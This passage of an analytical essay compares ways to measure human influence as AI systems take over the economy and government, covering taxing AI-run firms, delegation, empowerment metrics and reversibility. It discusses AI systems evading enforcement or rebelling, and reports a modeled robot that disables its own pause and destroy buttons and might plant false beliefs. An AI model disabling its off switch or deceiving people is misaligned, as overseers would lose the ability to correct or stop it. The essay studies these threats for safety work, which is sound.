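- *Kill switches* would go further, by letting people shut down or even destroy particular machines that they own. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that this could be extremely dangerous if done badly, and include it mainly to show how far control could go.

A basic income could keep everyone comfortable without raising the human share of wealth much, whereas a fund or a grant of stock would raise it directly.

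Capital is hard to tax because its owners can move it. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. The investor then puts all new investment in the other country. At an interest rate of 5%, the low-tax country has twice as much of the capital after around a decade. At 100%, this takes less than a year. Today factories need skilled workers, who mostly stay where they are. Fully automated factories could operate in empty deserts, international waters or space. A tax haven that attracted enough of them might outgrow the rest of the world and no longer be vulnerable to its sanctions.

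Trammell and Patel think only international cooperation could solve this, and they are not very hopeful. One advantage they see is that governments would no longer have to encourage work by letting people keep much of what they earn.

A deeper problem is that voters might lose their authority once governments could manage without their work. Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because they needed them as workers and soldiers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. People who lived on state payments could not threaten to strike, and each group would have a reason to argue that others deserved less. They would also have plenty of time to protest. He expects governments that tolerated the protests to fall behind those that restricted civil liberties, so whichever party won an election would face pressure to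 take power away from voters.

Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, especially the elderly. This shows that such transfers can last a long time. But nearly everyone who pays for pensions expects to grow old, and many have parents who depend on them. AI systems don't expect to become human, so they would have a comparable reason to pay only if they saw support for humans as part of a rule that would protect them too, which is how Assadi hopes they would see property.

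A tax also depends on a credible threat against anyone who refuses to pay. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI system that can either buy what humans own or steal it. If it steals, humans can punish it, but they do so only if punishment costs them less than the theft. The AI system knows this, so it buys only when humans would punish theft.

Suppose an AI-run company owes $10 billion in taxes. If shutting it down would cost the public $4 billion, the government can credibly threaten to do so, and the company pays. If hospitals and power grids depend on the company and a shutdown would cost $40 billion, the government would rather lose the taxes. The more a country relies on AI systems, the less it can enforce its laws against them, even if humans still write every law.

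Thompson finds that even an AI system that humans cannot punish may leave them something. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, taking too much drives them away. If they can't, a patient AI system still takes only part of what they produce, because ruined people produce less the following year. But both protections depend on humans producing something worth taking, so they would not help voters whose work has lost its value.

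Trammell and Patel suggest that people who aren't needed for production may still be able to cause enough destruction to demand a say, for example with engineered diseases. In a comment on their essay, Jan Kulveit replies that such weapons endanger people far more than they endanger a state that runs on machines. The weapons would also give that state a reason to want fewer people around.

### Delegation

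In the delegation world, humans own everything and hold every office, while AI systems make 95% of decisions and make them the way people want. Humanity has lost nearly all of its influence as measured by decision share, but none by the other three measures.

Suppose two towns each leave 95% of their decisions to AI systems. In the first, residents who dislike a new bus timetable can have it changed within a day. In the second, they complain for a year and nothing happens, because nobody knows how to change the system's instructions. The human share of decisions is 5% in both towns, whether or not the AI systems do what people want. The human shares of wealth, compute and authority are also the same, but only the first town can use its legal authority to change a decision.

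Taking back every decision would be slow. If the first town makes 100,000 decisions a month and people settle 5,000 of them, they would need 20 times their present capacity to settle them all. Even if their capacity doubled every year, getting there would take more than four years. But the residents can leave bus timetables to the AI system as long as they can tell when a timetable is bad, change the instructions, and replace the system if that doesn't work. A town that had a second system ready, and a few people who understood the buses, could do this quickly even with a decision share of 5%.

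Duvenaud argues that humanity could lose control even if every AI did what its owner wanted, because competition would push people to give it up. A company that stops to let people review its plans will lose customers to one that doesn't, so its owners may reasonably choose to review less. After enough such choices, nobody at the company may know how to run it. He expects politics to go the same way. Politicians who rely on AI advisers might represent voters better at first, which would make it harder to object as they gradually came to just repeat the advice.

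Monarchy is his example of how far this can go. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads with very little room to act. In Britain, a bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. The monarch still has the legal right to refuse, but using it now would probably cause a constitutional crisis. Humans who never overruled their AI systems could find that their own legal powers had become just as hard to use.

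The delegation world also depends on what it means for AI systems to do what people want. Kulveit criticises economic arguments for treating people's preferences as fixed, even though culture shapes them. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, they might gain the power Kitchen describes over what people want. Testing for convertibility would not reveal this, because people could still take back any decision but would no longer want to.

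## Which measure should judge alignment success

People who no longer want to take a decision back won't complain about losing it, so their contentment can't settle whether alignment has worked. A measure that could settle it would have to pass four tests:

- It predicts later control. People who score highly today should usually still be getting their way decades later.
- It is hard to game. No company or government should be able to raise the score cheaply without giving people more influence.
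- It doesn't depend on arbitrary units or weights. Reporting wealth in yuan instead of dollars, for example, shouldn't change the result.
- It separates faithful delegation from loss of control. A taxi passenger and a kidnap victim both leave the driving to someone else.

### Wealth

The best argument for using wealth as the measure is that people can convert it into almost anything else, including chips, lobbying and power stations. The philosopher John Rawls similarly compared people's advantages by their "primary goods", general-purpose resources that help with almost any goal.

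The economist Amartya Sen (1999) objects in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Someone whose income is well above the poverty line may still be badly off if she needs kidney dialysis. Humans in the owners-only world are in a similar position, because AI systems can refuse to sell them chips.

Wealth is a better measure if it counts only what people can freely spend. If humans own 90% of all wealth and AI systems own the rest, but AI managers can block the sale of three quarters of what humans own, then humans can freely spend 22.5% of the world's wealth and AI systems 10%. The human share of spendable wealth is then 69%, not 90%. But somebody first has to judge which assets people could really sell, and this can't be determined from price data. A government can also easily manipulate the measure by forbidding AI systems to own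 anything, which keeps the human share at 100%.

### The weakest share

An army with no fuel gains nothing from more tanks. If influence works like this, the kind of influence in which humanity's share is smallest limits what it can do. Using that share as the measure requires no weights, and nobody can raise it by acquiring whichever kind is easiest to get.

The score depends heavily on the list of holdings. In the delegation world, humans score 5% because they settle 5% of decisions. If an analyst listed stock-market trades separately, and computers made 99.9% of them, the score would drop to 0.1% even though nothing in the world had changed.

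One remedy is to list only what people couldn't do without and couldn't recover in time. Stock trading would probably come off the list, because people could close the exchanges for a few weeks. Electricity would stay, but delegated decisions would stay only where no human could take them over. This makes the weakest share much more useful, but the main difficulty becomes judging what people could recover, as it was with wealth.

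### Decisions and coalitions

Measures of who decides track control most closely, and they would probably change first, since managers can gain control of companies long before they own them. But the decision share fails the fourth test because it counts every delegated decision as a loss. RAND's coalition metrics do better because they count who could settle a question instead of who usually does.

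We could also count who can end each arrangement. Suppose a hospital lets an AI system schedule its operations, and any five of the nine people on its board can withdraw permission. Humans might make 2% of the scheduling decisions, but they can end the arrangement without anyone else's consent. If a new contract also required the supplier's AI agent to agree to the withdrawal, humans would still make 2% of the decisions, but the board could no longer end the arrangement by itself.

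Formal rights can lose their force through disuse, as the British monarch's veto did, so the hospital would also have to practise using its rights. It might schedule operations by hand one day a month and record how many it had to postpone. These drills are harder to fake than a count of approvals, which a company can raise to 100% by paying someone to click a button. Somebody would still have to decide how much the hospital's arrangement matters compared with a power station's.

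### The goals people can reach

Sen asks what people are able to do with their resources, which he calls their capabilities, rather than counting the resources themselves. AI researchers use a related mathematical measure called *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that someone's actions can carry into the future state of the world. A person who can choose between eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, because log₂ 8 = 3. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, where one agent has a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment even if it never opens the door.

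In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) argue that this definition is not clearly connected to reaching goals and does not account for human mistakes. They propose a different metric, mainly as an objective for AI systems to pursue, but it could also measure how much power people have. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) presented an earlier version called "ICCEA power".

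The metric starts from a list of possible goals. A goal is any set of states of the world, such as all the states in which a woman called Maya lives by the sea. Every possible state must satisfy at least one goal on the list, but nobody needs to know which goals Maya has.

For each goal, *C* is her capability to reach it if she tries, given a model of how she, other people and the AI system behave. Six axioms constrain *C*. It depends only on the probabilities of what happens. It is zero exactly when she has no chance of success, and it is 1 only once she has succeeded. Until then, it depends only on the capabilities she might have one step later, and it rises continuously with them. Finally, a possible next step that is equally likely in two situations makes no difference to which of them is better. Several formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest:

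*C* = 1 if Maya has reached the goal; otherwise *C* = γ × (expected *C* one step later)

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so delay lowers *C*. If γ is 0.99 per year and Maya is certain to succeed in ten years, *C* is 0.90.

Her individual power, *I*, combines her capabilities for all the goals:

*I* = log₂ (sum over goals of *C*^ζ)

Seven axioms lead to this formula:

- All goals count equally.
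- Power rises continuously with each capability.
- A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which of them gives her more power.
- Adding a goal she can't reach changes nothing.
- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises her power.
- Delaying everything equally leaves the ranking of situations unchanged.
- If her life has two unconnected parts, her power is the sum of her power in each.

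The first four axioms require a sum over goals. The next two make each term *C*^ζ, with ζ above 1, and the last requires taking the logarithm of the sum. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. If Maya is certain to reach whichever of four goals she picks, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she has a 50% chance of reaching whichever of eight goals she picks, she has log₂ (8 × 0.5²) = 1 bit.

Squaring (ζ = 2) favors reliability less than it may seem to. Heitzig and Potham work out the best menu for someone who makes more mistakes as the number of options grows. At ζ = 2, a person who is reasonably good at choosing has the most power when the menu is so long that she picks the option she wants only slightly more than half the time. At ζ = 10, the best menu is short enough that she picks correctly about 90% of the time.

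### From one person to everyone

People can gain power at one another's expense, so a company that measured only its customers' power could report a success while everyone else lost power. Yang and colleagues tested this in simulated grids where a user and a bystander each try to reach a series of goals, and an AI assistant moves boxes that may block their way. They trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment and compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would be under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

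The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions. Changing the assistant's objective changed the rate considerably on the same grids, so the layout alone didn't determine the result. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. The bystanders were simple programs that never adapted to the assistant, so the percentages don't predict how often real assistants would harm real people. The results do show that an assistant can harm a bystander without malice if its objective leaves the bystander out.

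Heitzig and Potham's formula for the whole population includes everyone:

*P* = −log₂ (sum over people of 2^(−ξ*I*))

Some of its nine axioms carry over from the individual case. Everyone counts equally, for example, and more power for anyone raises *P*. Others protect people with little power. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises *P*, as long as the stronger person stays at least as strong. Adding an all-powerful person changes nothing. And some losses to one person are so bad that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them. The number ξ sets how strong this protection is. For two people and ξ = 1, the results are as follows:

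| First person | Second person | *P* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.00 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.68 |
| 10 bits | 0 bits | 0.00 |

In the last row, the first person can reach about 1,000 goals, but *P* is practically zero because the second person has no choice. If everyone starts with 1 bit and ξ is 1, no gain to one other person can make up for someone losing their only bit. If ξ is 33, no gain to the rest of humanity can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham accept that this may seem extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. Two further formulas extend *P* over time and uncertain futures, giving extra weight to times and outcomes in which people have little power.

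This measure does well on the fourth test. If residents can easily change a bus timetable that an AI system wrote, their capability to get a different timetable is high, even if they never ask for one. If nobody can change the system's instructions, that capability is near zero. The measure also answers much of Kulveit's worry about AI systems shaping what people want. Sen observes that people deprived for a long time often adjust their desires to what they can get. They might say in a survey that they are satisfied, but a count of all the goals they might have had would still show the loss.

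### What the empowerment measure leaves out

*P* contains no term for the power of AI systems, so it can't measure the human share of power. Heitzig and Potham mention that a robot doing research might gain more power than the people it reports to, because only the robot could understand some of its findings. They consider it debatable whether this matters if people gain power too. It matters a good deal if people and AI systems later compete for the same land. Heitzig and Potham also postpone studying people's power over one another's ability to reach goals, which covers much of politics.

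The list of goals brings back the problem of arbitrary weights. Suppose the list has 1,000 goals about decorating a house and one about voting out a government. Someone who could be sure of reaching any of them would lose only 0.0014 bits if elections ended. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to draw up a list. But then the result depends on how finely the AI's model divides the world into states.

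A birth can also lower the score even though nobody has lost anything. Two people with 2 bits each have a *P* of 1.00, while three such people have a *P* of 0.42. Heitzig and Potham expect population problems like this on a large scale, along with disputes over who counts as human.

The measure can also rise when people lose an important safeguard. Heitzig and Potham model a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons, and whose help raises one person's power from 90 bits to 100. The robot leaves the pause button working only if the chance that she presses it at each opportunity is below about 1 in 11. It disables the destroy button unless she is very unlikely to press it. The more people depend on a machine, the more power they lose when it stops, so disabling the off switch can raise the measure. A robot might likewise give people false beliefs about one another if that helped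 them cooperate.

As a partial remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest calculating power on the assumption that the robot has some chance of breaking down or turning against people. Anyone using the metric to judge alignment could go further and report people's power both with and without the AI's help. If people had 10 bits with it and 2 without, the second figure would be a better guide to their bargaining position.

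### The agreement rule

Sen's work also suggests a way to use several measures without choosing weights. We can often compare two things without an exact scale. Sen points out, for example, that we don't need a precise measure of happiness to judge that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost.

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, imagines a man called Ashraf who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh but kill nobody, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Even after thinking as carefully as possible, Ashraf may be unable to rank the two, but he knows that either would be better than the destruction of all of Iraq. His ranking is a *partial ordering*, which leaves some pairs unranked. Sen calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. Ashraf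 has two maximal options and no optimal one, and he can reasonably choose either.

The *agreement rule* applies this idea to human influence. Humanity has gained or lost ground only if every accepted measure shows it. In the three scenarios, the four measures favour different worlds:

| Comparison | Wealth | Compute | Authority | Decisions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners only and voters only | Owners | Tie | Voters | Voters | None |
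| Delegation and owners only | Delegation | Delegation | Delegation | Owners | None |
| Delegation and voters only | Delegation | Delegation | Tie | Voters | None |

The rule can't rank any of these pairs, but it is more useful for comparing each world with 2026. Humans now hold nearly all wealth, compute and authority by the scenarios' counting rules. If they also settle more than 30% of consequential decisions, which seems likely although nobody has measured it, the owners-only world is a loss on all four measures. The other two worlds tie with 2026 on at least one measure, so the rule can't rank them against it. A looser version that ignores ties would count all three worlds as losses.

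Under the looser version, delegation counts as a loss only because we include the decision share. If we replaced that with the share of decisions people could reverse, a world where they could reverse every decision would count as no worse than 2026. Choosing which measures to accept can therefore change the result, much as choosing weights does in an index.

Sen distinguishes gaps in a ranking that would remain after all possible reasoning from gaps that more information might fill. The choice between owning most wealth and holding most public offices may be of the first kind. Comparing 2026 with the delegation world is partly of the second kind, because it depends on a decision share that somebody could measure. Sen thinks people can choose before a ranking is complete. In the legend, Buridan's ass starved because it couldn't tell which of two haystacks was better, though either would have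 saved it.

Critics of Sen reply that partial orderings fail when principles conflict, which is when people need guidance, and that only a theory that ranks the principles can help. Sen answers that many urgent questions don't need such a theory. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would have disagreed about the ideal society, but both wanted to abolish slavery. This answer is convincing for injustices as plain as slavery, but people may find it harder to agree about a gradual loss of influence. Reaching no verdict also favors carrying on if everyone treats it as permission to do so. Governments would have to decide in advance what to do when the measures disagree, for example by pausing further handovers of authority until someone has investigated.

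Adding measures can also easily sabotage the rule. A company could argue for including total human wealth in dollars, which might rise for decades while every human share fell, and the rule could then never show a loss. A short list of measures may be enough, though. *Approximating unanimity orderings* examines a similar rule for income inequality, under which one country counts as more equal than another only if it is more equal on every index in an infinite set. In data for 80 countries, three or four indices could reproduce the full comparison with 99% accuracy if two of them focused on the very top and very bottom incomes. The indices researchers normally use may miss most of the disagreements. A list of influence measures should likewise include some that are very different from each other, not just several versions of wealth.

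The agreement rule can also help with numbers like ξ. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) studies partial rankings for cases such as pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. Suppose two people have 2 bits of power each in one world, and 1 bit and 6 bits in another. Heitzig and Potham's formula ranks the unequal world higher if ξ is 0.5 and lower if ξ is 1. If both values seem reasonable, the agreement rule doesn't rank either world above the other. It does rank a third world, in which both people have 3 bits, above the first, because the formula gives that result at any value of ξ.

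### Dashboards and purposes

The simplest alternative is a dashboard that displays every measure without combining them. This avoids what Ravallion, in *Mashup Indices of Development*, calls a "mashup index", a composite whose makers are free to set most of its parts because theory gives little guidance. A dashboard also keeps information that the agreement rule discards, since the rule counts a 1-point fall in the decision share the same as a 60-point fall.

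But a dashboard can hide how problems overlap. Imagine ten power companies. Three have no human who can run the grid, three have no contractual right to switch off their AI system, and three have no backup system. These could be nine different companies, each with two safeguards left, or the same three companies with none. A dashboard would show 30% for each problem either way. *Beyond GDP* (Alkire, Evans and Foster, 2025) compares dashboards and composite indices with a third approach, multidimensional measures based on counting. Analysts who use such measures for poverty count how many deprivations each person has. Counting each company's missing safeguards in the same way would show whether any company lacks all three.

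Much of the dispute over the best measure also disappears once we ask what it is for. An early warning should go off before people lose the power to respond, even if it sometimes gives false alarms. The agreement rule is a poor early warning because wealth may be the last measure to fall. It is better to investigate whenever any measure falls sharply. If each of four independent measures gives a false alarm in 5% of years, at least one will do so in about 19% of years, which is tolerable if an alarm only starts an investigation.

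A legal limit needs a figure that inspectors can check and that won't be revised when later data comes in, such as a count of chips. Such a figure is cruder than a measure used for early warning, but harder to dispute in court.

A final judgment of whether alignment has worked should depend more on what people can do than on what they own or how many decisions they make. A version of Heitzig and Potham's measure, calculated without the AI systems' help, seems the best candidate. Its dependence on the list of goals is a serious weakness, but the agreement rule can reduce the problem, because a loss of power that appears on every reasonable list doesn't depend on anyone's choice of list.

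### Influence and good outcomes

Even a perfect measure of influence might not measure success. Wei Dai noticed that people used "strategy-stealing assumption" both for the premise about flexible influence and for the stronger claim that this influence would lead to an acceptable outcome. Christiano had used the phrase in the stronger sense, and Dai suggested a separate term for each meaning.

The difference matters because people can waste influence. They might neglect the distant future in ways they would regret if they thought about it longer. Christiano similarly fears that people will give resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. That would lower the human share, but people could also keep 99% of everything and use it badly.

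In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Carlsmith distinguished labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard to protect their children don't do the guarding, but their values direct it. Similarly, humans who couldn't compete as workers might get AI systems to pursue human values for them, which would be faithful delegation.

But Carlsmith thinks good values could lose even if AI systems did exactly what people wanted. He imagines "locusts" that want only to spread through space and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. People who wanted to use the galaxy for something couldn't copy that strategy without destroying what they were competing for. A commenter on the talk gave about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space, in which case locusts couldn't take what others already held. If defenders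 don't have the advantage, humans might have to choose between keeping their share of resources and using it for what they value.

### A peaceful fall in the human share

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, questions whether humans need to keep their share of influence. He distinguishes violent from peaceful disempowerment. In the peaceful case, humans lose most of their relative wealth and authority, but nobody attacks or robs them, and they may live better than before.

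Barnett's main argument is that it shouldn't matter whether a mind is biological or artificial. We let children grow up, gain legal freedoms and eventually run the world, so he thinks we should let AI systems do the same if they have the kind of minds that entitle people to freedom. He also asks us to imagine humans genetically engineered to serve their parents, whose makers "corrected" any wish to do something else. Most people would find that horrifying, and Barnett sees an attitude like the makers' in much alignment work. He accepts that we know far less about how AI systems will behave than about how children will, so he would extend freedoms gradually.

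The choice of measure depends a lot on what AI systems turn out to be like. If they have rich preferences of their own, as Barnett expects, a future they run could be worth a great deal. If they have no experiences and no preferences that matter morally, handing them the future could mean losing most of its value. Whatever their moral status, humans with little power couldn't ensure that a peaceful arrangement stayed peaceful. Barnett answers this objection by arguing that AI systems with legal freedoms would have less reason to rebel, which makes peace more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

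If Barnett is right, a fall in the human share isn't a failure in itself, and how it happened matters. Parents may end up with the same small share of their family's wealth because their children have done well or because a child has cheated them.

### Losses people can reverse

Other writers care more about whether people could raise the human share of influence again than about how low it falls. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if people have also lost any realistic way to restore their influence. Handing over authority isn't enough, because humans may still have rights they can use, other systems they can switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

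By this criterion, a 5% human share that people could restore within a year is better than a 40% share that they could never raise. The criterion also explains why the repairs to the other measures kept depending on whether people could recover influence, since wealth is valuable if people can spend it on control and delegation is safe if they can end it.

Reversibility is hard to measure because it concerns what would happen if people tried to take back control. They can also lose that ability while nobody is using it. If they had a 1% chance each year of losing it permanently, they would have about a 60% chance of still having it after 50 years. Regular drills would help, but a small test wouldn't prove that people could reverse everything at once.

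Complete reversibility would also conflict with Barnett's proposal. Legal freedoms are worth little to AI systems if humans can cancel them at any time, and AI systems without secure rights may have more reason to rebel. A narrower requirement, that people be able to refuse to deal with AI systems and still live decently, might avoid some of this conflict. People could give AI systems property that nobody may confiscate, while keeping enough farms, power stations and trained staff of their own to support themselves.
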